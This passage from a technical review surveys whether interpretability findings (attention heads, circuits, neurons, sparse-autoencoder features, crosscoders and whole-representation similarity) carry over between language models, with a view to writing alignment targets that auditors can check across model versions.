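Training a model from a new seed is a cleaner test of universality than comparing it with a later checkpoint or a larger model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 types of small transformer, with 50 seeds for each type with two, four or eight layers and five for each 12-layer type. They recorded each head's attention pattern (how strongly each token attends to each earlier one) on 100 prompts. For each head, they then found the most similar head in the same layer of each model trained from another seed, and averaged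 these similarities. A score of 1 means every other model has a head with an identical pattern.

The middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the lowest scores were between about 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Longer prompts also lowered the scores. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, though the best match for a middle-layer head was often in a neighbouring layer.

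Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, also made the heads of deeper models more stable and left predictive performance nearly unchanged. Two developers using the same design and data could therefore get equally good models whose heads are easier or harder to match up, depending on an optimiser setting that neither chose for this purpose.

Part of the dip in the middle layers may come from the way Bali and colleagues measured similarity. They also found that heads in the early and late layers tend to resemble other heads in their own layer, which makes a good match easier to find there. The measure compares only where heads attend, not what they do with the information. Name movers and copy-suppression heads both attend to earlier names, but name movers raise a name's logit while copy-suppression heads lower it. Two heads with a high similarity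 score can therefore still have different roles. A role may also be present despite a low score, because several heads may share it.

The residual stream, the running total to which every head and MLP block adds its output, was more similar across seeds than the heads were. Bali and colleagues used different measures for the residual stream and the heads, so the scores are hard to compare directly. But the result fits what happened in Pythia, where heads changed roles without affecting the final answer.

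It's unclear what to expect from larger models. The largest model in this experiment had 124 million parameters, and the trend with depth was unfavourable. But in Pythia, larger models had steadier circuits during training. These findings are compatible, because a circuit might settle early in each training run but on different heads each time.

#### Copying without attention heads

Some language models have no attention heads. Mamba, for instance, reads text from left to right and updates an internal state at every token. Each layer also has a short convolution, which blends a token with the few before it. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Pythia-160M, which uses the same tokens and was trained on the same dataset.

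They found an induction circuit in Mamba with much the same structure as the one in transformers. The main difference is that Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, which they call an "off-by-one" pattern. In the earlier example, information about "Ada" would enter the state at "Lovelace". The convolution causes this delay, and it seems to do roughly what a previous-token head does in a transformer, which is to link each token to the one before it. An auditor who expected to find or remove "Ada" at its own position might miss it.

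Wang and colleagues also compared individual features of the two models. The average correlation between a Pythia feature and its closest match was 0.74 in Mamba and 0.76 in a second Pythia model with a different seed, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. These results are encouraging for alignment targets that refer to functions, but they come from one pair of small models, and induction is one of the simplest things a language model does.

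### When do two circuits count as one mechanism?

The comparisons so far have mostly been between models. Two papers from 2026 look for several circuits inside a single model, and their results seem to conflict at first. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits that looked different but did the same thing. Rai and colleagues found that different versions of one task can rely on different mechanisms.

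#### Different edges, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a pure copying task. The prompt has six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. In each of four conditions, they drew random words from a different frequency band, ranging from rarer words to very common ones. In a fifth condition, they sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They searched for a circuit three times per condition, with fresh words each time, in each of five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

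The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. In Pythia-1.4B, it averaged 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits came from the search itself, which removes edges one by one and has to choose between several that would do. A researcher who had extracted only one circuit for rare words and one for common words might well mistake this difference for evidence that the model copies them in different ways.

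Further tests gave no reliable sign that the bands used different mechanisms:

- Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit raised accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- Except in the smallest model, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- When the experimenters replaced the internal state for one prompt with the state for a prompt from another band, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model, and just as often as it did within a band.

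Most of the heads that do the copying were in the part of the circuit common to all five conditions, including all the heads labelled as induction heads in Pythia-1B. But defining the mechanism as only the shared edges would be a mistake, because in Pythia-1.4B those edges alone kept only 13.7% of the circuit's accuracy.

To check that their test could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and to give an answer memorised in training after another. In six of these models, they first confirmed that the two behaviours depended on different components. Circuits for the two behaviours overlapped by only 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same behaviour, and edges specific to one behaviour did not help with the other. A useful alignment target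 might also refer to the distinction between reading an answer from the text and recalling it, for example in a system that has to answer from a client's documents.

The scores also depended heavily on which connections the test left intact. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges. This more lenient method raised the accuracy of the part common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an auditor who uses it could easily accept an incomplete circuit.

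#### One task, several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues changed the task more substantially. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, differing in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One of the tasks was to remember which object is in which box. For each variant, they found a circuit made up of the top 5% of edges, then tried it on another variant of the same task. They counted a failure if it fell short of that variant's own circuit by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. The results for the 136 pairs of variants were:

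| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The clearest failure came from replacing names with letters, so that "Person X" and "Person Y" go to the store and the prompt ends with "Person X gave a drink to Person". In all three models, the circuit for names did worse on letters than the circuit for letters did, and vice versa. In GPT-2, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for letters. On names, the circuit for letters scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit for names. One plausible reason is that the new prompt ends with "Person", which has already appeared before both X and Y, so induction heads can contribute directly to the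 answer.

Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can have high faithfulness and still combine several mechanisms. In GPT-2, a circuit for repeated sequences scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, which is worse than corrupting every edge. But a single circuit they found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both, and most of its edges came from the two tasks' separate circuits. If a company certified a "circuit for honest answers" on a mixed set of questions, that circuit could likewise combine several mechanisms, and a new model might have only some of them.

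#### How far the two papers conflict

The two papers agree on copying. In all nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants, the circuits transferred in both directions, even though they shared only some of their edges. Both papers also judge circuits mainly by testing them under other conditions.

The remaining differences come largely from what each paper varied and how it measured success. Changing how common the words are leaves the computation for copying the same, whereas adding a third person to a sentence, or labelling people with letters, could easily require extra steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly counted right answers, while Rai and colleagues measured how much of the right answer's lead the circuit recovered. A circuit that recovers 60% of the lead may still pick the right name nearly every time, so measuring the lead reveals differences that counting right answers would miss.

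I don't think the 136 pairs show that most variants have their own mechanism. Rai and colleagues treat the 86 one-way results as ambiguous, since one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap. Their allowance for noise covers the choice of test prompts but not random variation between searches, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found to be large, at least in the edges selected.

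In GPT-2, some of the apparent difference between names and letters seems to come from a search that found a mediocre circuit. The circuit for names that scored 0.56 on letters came from prompts with the two names in either order. A circuit found only on prompts that mention the giver first scored 0.77 on letters, close to the 0.83 of the letters' own circuit. It also scored higher than the mixed-order circuit on the mixed-order prompts (0.85 against 0.73). Still, the circuit for letters did much worse than the giver-first circuit on giver-first prompts (0.62 against 0.85), and circuits failed to transfer between names and letters in three models from different developers, which makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to chance.

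Together, the papers suggest that neither a difference in edges nor a shared task name is good evidence of whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same name-mover head can carry different internal signals for different sentence templates while keeping its overall role.

### Naming a head or naming a role

Suppose a developer wants a model to take people's names from its input. The developer might write a target in which the name comes from "head 9 in layer 9", or from "whichever heads move the name".

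A target that names a particular attention head would not reliably stay correct through even one training run. In Pythia-160M, a target that named head 6 in layer 4 would have been correct from about 4 billion to 30 billion training tokens, and wrong for most of the training after that. The failure would be easy to overlook because the head still produces readings, even though they have little to do with moving names. A developer who trained the model again with a new seed would have to search for a matching head, and this would be impossible in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

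The target "whichever heads move the name" would have carried over much better. It applied in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and at the checkpoints tested after the circuit had formed. None of these studies traced the whole indirect-object circuit across seeds, but models of different sizes start from different weights, so the results across sizes are some indirect evidence that the target would carry over to a new seed too. For an architecture like Mamba, the target would have to refer to "components" instead of "heads", and none of these studies checked whether Mamba has a counterpart of the name movers.

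The role-based version requires more work from the auditor. Someone has to define the role by a test, as Tigges and colleagues did when they required that a head copy names and that removing it hurt performance. The auditor has to run that test in each new model and measure the direction of the effect, since copy-suppression heads help in one model and hurt in another. The target should also state which kinds of prompt it covers, because a circuit certified on "John" and "Mary" may not account for what the model does with "Person X" and "Person Y".

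It also matters whether the target requires a mechanism or forbids all others. In Pythia, name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the model's performance on the indirect-object task, but not necessarily all of it. The model would meet a target that requires these heads to contribute to the answer. If the target also forbids anything else from influencing the answer, the auditor would have to explain the rest of the performance, and finding the name movers doesn't help much with that.

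## Single neurons and learned feature dictionaries

Attention heads are large and can each do several jobs, so smaller units might recur more reliably across models. If they do, a target could be defined as a single neuron or an entry in a list of features, and an auditor could look for the same item in the next model.

### Universal neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of text through versions of GPT-2 trained from five different seeds and recorded how each neuron responded. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose responses correlated with it most closely. With tens of thousands of candidates, a fairly good match can arise by chance, so they repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged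 across the other models, was more than 0.5 higher with real neurons than with the mixtures.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed the threshold, about 1.3%. The proportion was similar in Pythia-160M and reached 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The threshold is arbitrary, but the models being compared had the same architecture and training dataset, which favours matches. Models with different architectures would presumably have fewer.

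The neurons that recurred were unusually easy to interpret. One fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical text. The recurring neurons were mostly inactive but occasionally fired very strongly, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using a similar test on 5 million tokens. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% in the last two layers. A neuron that stayed universal still had a close match in another model, but it did not necessarily still respond to the same thing.

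Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the other neurons. Removing those in the first layer did the most damage. It is surprising that the other 94% or so of neurons mattered so little, and the result needs checking on larger models and more text. Even if it holds, a randomly chosen neuron used as an alignment target has at best about a one-in-twenty chance of having a close counterpart in a model trained from a different seed.

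### How a sparse autoencoder works

One reason for the low figures is that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A network can also spread one feature over many neurons, in which case the feature might recur even though no single neuron does. Researchers try to recover such features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

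1. The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, *z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), where *h* is the activation. The function σ sets negative strengths to zero. In the TopK design, it also sets all but the *k* largest to zero.
2. The decoder holds one direction per feature, called its decoder vector. It multiplies each vector by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ.

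In the original design, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. TopK needs no such penalty because *k* already limits how many are active. A typical autoencoder for GPT-2 small might describe an activation of 768 numbers with 64 features out of a dictionary of 16,384.

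Some researchers hoped that these dictionaries would list all the features in a model, so that they could check properties such as "the model never lies". A complete list would be close to the periodic table that Olah and colleagues imagined, if there is one correct list to find.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training several autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, with only the autoencoder's own seed changed. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors both gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

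Only 30% of features were shared across seeds for one layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,000. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this explanation predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it and responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

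This experiment changed only the dictionary, not the model. If an auditor trained one dictionary on an old model and another on its successor, and found that 30% of the features matched, this would therefore not be evidence that the models differ, because two dictionaries trained on the old model might match no better. Any comparison between models needs the match rate between dictionaries trained on the same model as a baseline. A target that refers to "feature 4,512" also depends on a particular dictionary, so the auditor could lose track of the feature by retraining the autoencoder, even if the model hasn't changed.

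### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other dictionaries. The average was about 75%, higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule used only decoder vectors. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95% of the time, and 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time.

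Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random stable or unstable features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Deleting stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less than half as often, and many responded to surface details such as capital letters or pieces of words.

Unstable features also had more in common across dictionaries than the matching suggested. Their decoder vectors were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, which was similar across seeds. For example, if some activations lie in a plane, three directions spaced 120° apart can reproduce any point in it, using at most two of them at a time. Rotating all three by 60° gives a second set that works equally well. No direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the second, so the matching rule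 would pair none of them, even though both sets describe the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in a real model. In GPT-2, the region had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so knowing it narrows the search for a particular feature only a little.

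The design of the autoencoder made a big difference. These are the results for four designs applied to the same GPT-2 layer, with roughly the same number of active features:

| Design | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained for several values of *k* | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
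| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The original design is much more stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Training the TopK version for longer reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

Stability is still a useful check on a candidate feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, hardly any features were stable, yet automatically written explanations of them could score well. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model. But an auditor who discards every unstable feature could miss a backdoor, because its signal might fire very rarely and contribute almost nothing to average performance, as unstable features tend to do.

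### One dictionary for two models

Instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards, one can train a single dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. It reads the activations of models A and B for the same text and computes one strength *f*ᵢ for each feature. Each feature has two decoder vectors, *a*ᵢ for model A and *b*ᵢ for model B, and training minimises

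‖*h*ᴬ − *ĥ*ᴬ‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − *ĥ*ᴮ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖)

The two lengths show whether a feature belongs to one model or both. Researchers call the feature shared if ‖*a*ᵢ‖ / (‖*a*ᵢ‖ + ‖*b*ᵢ‖) is near 0.5, exclusive to A if it is near 1, and exclusive to B if it is near 0. Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model.

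The method tends to overstate sharing, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 5 in each model it describes and adds 2 to the penalty for each. A feature shared by two models then improves the total by 6, and an exclusive one by only 3. Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, so training fills them mainly with shared ones. Exclusive features have to be active more often to be included, and many end up combining unrelated things.

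Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. The A-only features can neither read from model B nor contribute to its reconstruction. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it also produced more false alarms, including shared concepts it listed as exclusive.

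In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the new design found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found a less exclusive version of the Qwen feature but not the Llama one. The number of exclusive features does not measure how much the models differ, because Jiralerspong and Bricken set it in advance, here at 5% of the dictionary.

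They consider false alarms acceptable in a safety audit because missing a difference is worse. The same applies to portable targets, because wrongly treating a feature as shared could let the new model pass a meaningless test.

Standard crosscoders also err in the other direction. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, warns that decoder lengths can exaggerate differences when training splits one shared mechanism across several features. It therefore trains a null crosscoder as a control, and accepts the real crosscoder only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

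### Does a low cosine show that a feature is not shared?

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) offer a different argument that crosscoders overstate sharing. They separately trained two five-layer language models, one standard and one a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared, but the two decoder vectors of these features had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the features were not really shared.

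This doesn't follow, because separately trained models have no common coordinate axes. If we rotated all the activations at one layer of a model and adjusted the surrounding weights to undo the rotation, the model would give the same outputs and every feature would fire on the same inputs, but the features' directions would change. After a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the cosine between a feature's old and new directions would typically differ from zero by only about 0.04. Two models could therefore share every feature and still produce the result that Chaudhari and colleagues found. Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial data includes concepts that are shared by construction, but a random transformation gives them different directions in the second model.

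The cosine between decoder vectors is more informative when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the same axes. Lindsey and colleagues found that the decoder vectors of shared features in the two versions of Claude were almost always closely aligned. For the few thousand exceptions, they suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Chaudhari and colleagues interpreted poorly aligned vectors the same way in a case where that interpretation does not apply.

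Their remedy has the same weakness because it requires some features to have an identical decoder vector in both models. A cosine of 1 is therefore guaranteed for those features and is not evidence that the models share them. Their conclusion could still be right, since the argument about limited dictionary space applies to their models too. Some of the other shared features had cosines near −1, which are very unlikely for unrelated axes and remain unexplained.

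A sound comparison has to use something both models share, such as the text they process. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models that fire on the same tokens. Using measures that ignore rotation, they found that the paired features were arranged similarly in the models' middle layers. But they kept only about 10% to 30% of the pairs after removing poor matches.

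Features can also be compared through the output vocabulary. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) converts each decoder vector into the words it makes more or less likely, and compares those. This works even for models of different widths, but it captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, not what later layers do with it. For two models of equal width, the paper compares the raw vectors, on the grounds that both have the GPT-2 architecture. Equal width makes it possible to calculate the cosine, but doesn't ensure that the models share the same axes.

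### Dictionaries designed to be shared

A crosscoder computes one strength per feature from both models together, so a shared feature appears to fire in both by construction. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) removed this dependence on joint computation. They trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and during half the training steps a single model determines which features are active.

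The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries for each model. When 128 features were selected independently for each model on the same piece of text, all four models had about 59 in common on average. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, by training only an encoder and a decoder for it. This achieved 97% of the reconstruction quality of that model's own dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a dictionary trained on four models, where the overlap in active features was about 0.6 and was no lower for a fifth model added later.

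These results are encouraging for portability because a feature can keep the same number, and perhaps the same description, from model to model. But training rewards the encoders for agreeing, so some of the agreement reflects the method. A feature that fires on the same inputs in two models may also have different effects in each. To test whether features play related roles, Ognev and colleagues used a published method that gives each feature an input score and an output score in each model. Between models, the input scores correlated at only 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. Steering with the same feature often pushed all four models toward the same concept, but some features that detected particular tokens had no steering effect.

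*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines a shared dictionary with a private one for each model and uses a learned gate to divide the features between them. This design allows for features that don't carry over between models.

### The same concepts in different layers

Two models may also represent the same concepts at different depths. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, separated these questions by comparing two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust. For a concept such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote many programs that contained one and selected the neurons that were active in all of them. He then removed the neurons that were also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The fraction of selected neurons that remained measures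 how much of the circuitry is specific to the concept.

The ranking of concepts by how much dedicated circuitry they had was broadly similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but the circuitry was in different places. The specific neurons were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Their relative depths also differed, at about two thirds of the way through Qwen and a fifth of the way through DeepSeek. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found matching features at similar relative depths in Pythia and Mamba, so an auditor can't rely on either pattern.

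The agreement on concepts is also limited. In Qwen, nine Rust keywords related to types and traits had strongly overlapping sets of neurons, but Wilam did not detect this group in DeepSeek. A similar ranking shows that the same concepts have relatively more neurons in each model, but not that the models compute those concepts in the same way.

The difference in location also depends on how one measures it. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its output was above 0.5 or below -0.5, and used the same threshold at every layer of both models, so differences in the overall size of activations could affect the result. Linear probes distinguished the concepts from the bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, including those where few neurons passed the threshold. Wilam also removed the concept-specific neurons, but only in Qwen and only for Python. Four concepts showed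 the expected loss clearly and two showed it marginally, but for `break`, removing random neurons had a larger effect than removing the concept-specific ones.

A target for these models could therefore refer to "the representation of a loop", but not to "the representation of a loop at layer 18". An auditor would have to find the layer separately in each model by intervening at several depths, since a probe may succeed at all of them.

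## Whether whole representations converge as models grow

Matching features one by one is difficult, partly because two dictionaries can divide the same activations in different ways. Researchers can instead compare how two models arrange a whole set of inputs, for instance which photographs or sentences they place close together. If capable models arrange inputs more and more alike, a concept found in one model is more likely to exist in its successor.

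### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks with different objectives, training data and even types of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and networks that learn to predict them well enough come to represent the world that produced them.

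Huh and colleagues' evidence came from two experiments. In the first, they scored 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks, grouped them by how many tasks they could do, and measured how similarly the models in each group arranged 1,000 photographs. Models that could do more tasks arranged the photographs more similarly. In the second, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared how vision models arranged the pictures with how language models arranged the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

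They suggested three causes of convergence:

- **Task generality:** fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few.
- **Capacity:** if there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it.
- **Simplicity:** networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly, which would rule out many complicated alternatives.

They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world where every event has one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information. The networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the best solution, the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. If dog leads make up 1% of all observations but 50% of those near a dog, the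 ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. The ratio is the same for pictures and captions because both record the same events, so both networks learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to depict. More detailed captions improved the match between language and vision models. This limitation matters for alignment targets because honesty and the user's intentions are also hard to show in a picture.

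*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share semantic structure but sees no good reason to claim further that their representations converge to reality. It argues that representations cannot converge to events in the world, because those events are not representations. An alignment target that carries over between models doesn't depend on that further claim, because it only requires the next model to resemble the last one in the relevant respect.

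### Global and local similarity

Separately trained models have no common axes, so these studies compare the relations between inputs within each model. For *n* inputs, let *K* be a table whose entry *K*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first model's activations for inputs *i* and *j*, after subtracting the average activation. Let *L* be the same table for the second model. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

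CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

This is a global measure, because every pair of inputs counts, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is local. For each input *i*, one lists the *k* inputs closest to it in each model, *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*), and calculates what fraction the lists have in common:

mKNN = average over *i* of |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

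If two models typically agree on four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours, the score is 0.4.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two models each place statements in four tight, equally large clusters, centred on these points:

| Statements | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True, geography | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| False, geography | (−10, 10) | (−10, 10) |
| True, medicine | (10, −10) | (−10, −10) |
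| False, medicine | (−10, −10) | (10, −10) |

If the arrangement within each cluster is the same in both models, every statement has the same nearest neighbours and the local score is 1. But the two medical clusters have swapped places, so CKA is only about 0.5.

Huh and colleagues used the local measure for their main results after trying CKA and finding only a "very weak trend", even among models of the same type. They argued that it may not matter exactly how different a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are.

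### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is width, the number of entries in each activation. If two models' activations over *n* inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1 and widths *d*₁ and *d*₂, each covariance between an entry of one and an entry of the other is small, but there are *d*₁*d*₂ of them, so their squares add up to *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1) on average.

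As a result, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n* while *d* is small compared with *n*. For two representations of equal width made of independent Gaussian numbers, it is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, which lowers these figures, but wider models can still look more similar by chance. Gröger and colleagues also proved that width can inflate CKA when two models have something in common.

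The local measure has a much lower chance level. If two models are unrelated, a neighbour on one list has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being on the other. For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.01, whatever the width. The 0.16 in the picture-caption experiment was therefore about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

Greater depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144. Gröger and colleagues proved that the highest chance score exceeds the average by at most a constant times √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of pairs, so the effect grows slowly.

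They correct for both problems by shuffling:

1. Calculate the score *s* with each picture matched to its own caption, and keep the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle in every layer, and again keep the best score. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Find the threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time.
4. Report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

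Suppose a wide pair of models has a raw CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80, while a narrow pair has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.27, so the narrow pair is slightly more similar.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the picture-caption experiment with 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they then saw no systematic increase with model size. For another global measure, which first rotates one model's activations to fit the other's, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, a local measure, it stayed near 0.85. The pattern was the same when they compared video with text, though only the larger video models showed the local trend.

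They also tried a version of CKA that mainly responds to inputs close together, and found no alignment after the correction. As models become more capable, they therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

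The correction weakens later claims of global convergence more than it weakens Huh and colleagues' main results, which used the local measure. It also doesn't prove that models share no global structure. A corrected score can be well above zero without rising with scale, and Gröger and colleagues describe their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence.

### Are the shared relations only local?

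You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore designed a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* inputs with the shortest total length. The score is the fraction of links that appear in both models' trees.

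After the same correction for chance, the trees overlapped more than chance would predict in all 204 pairs of models, and the overlap generally rose with model size. Across the pairs, the overlap score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score.

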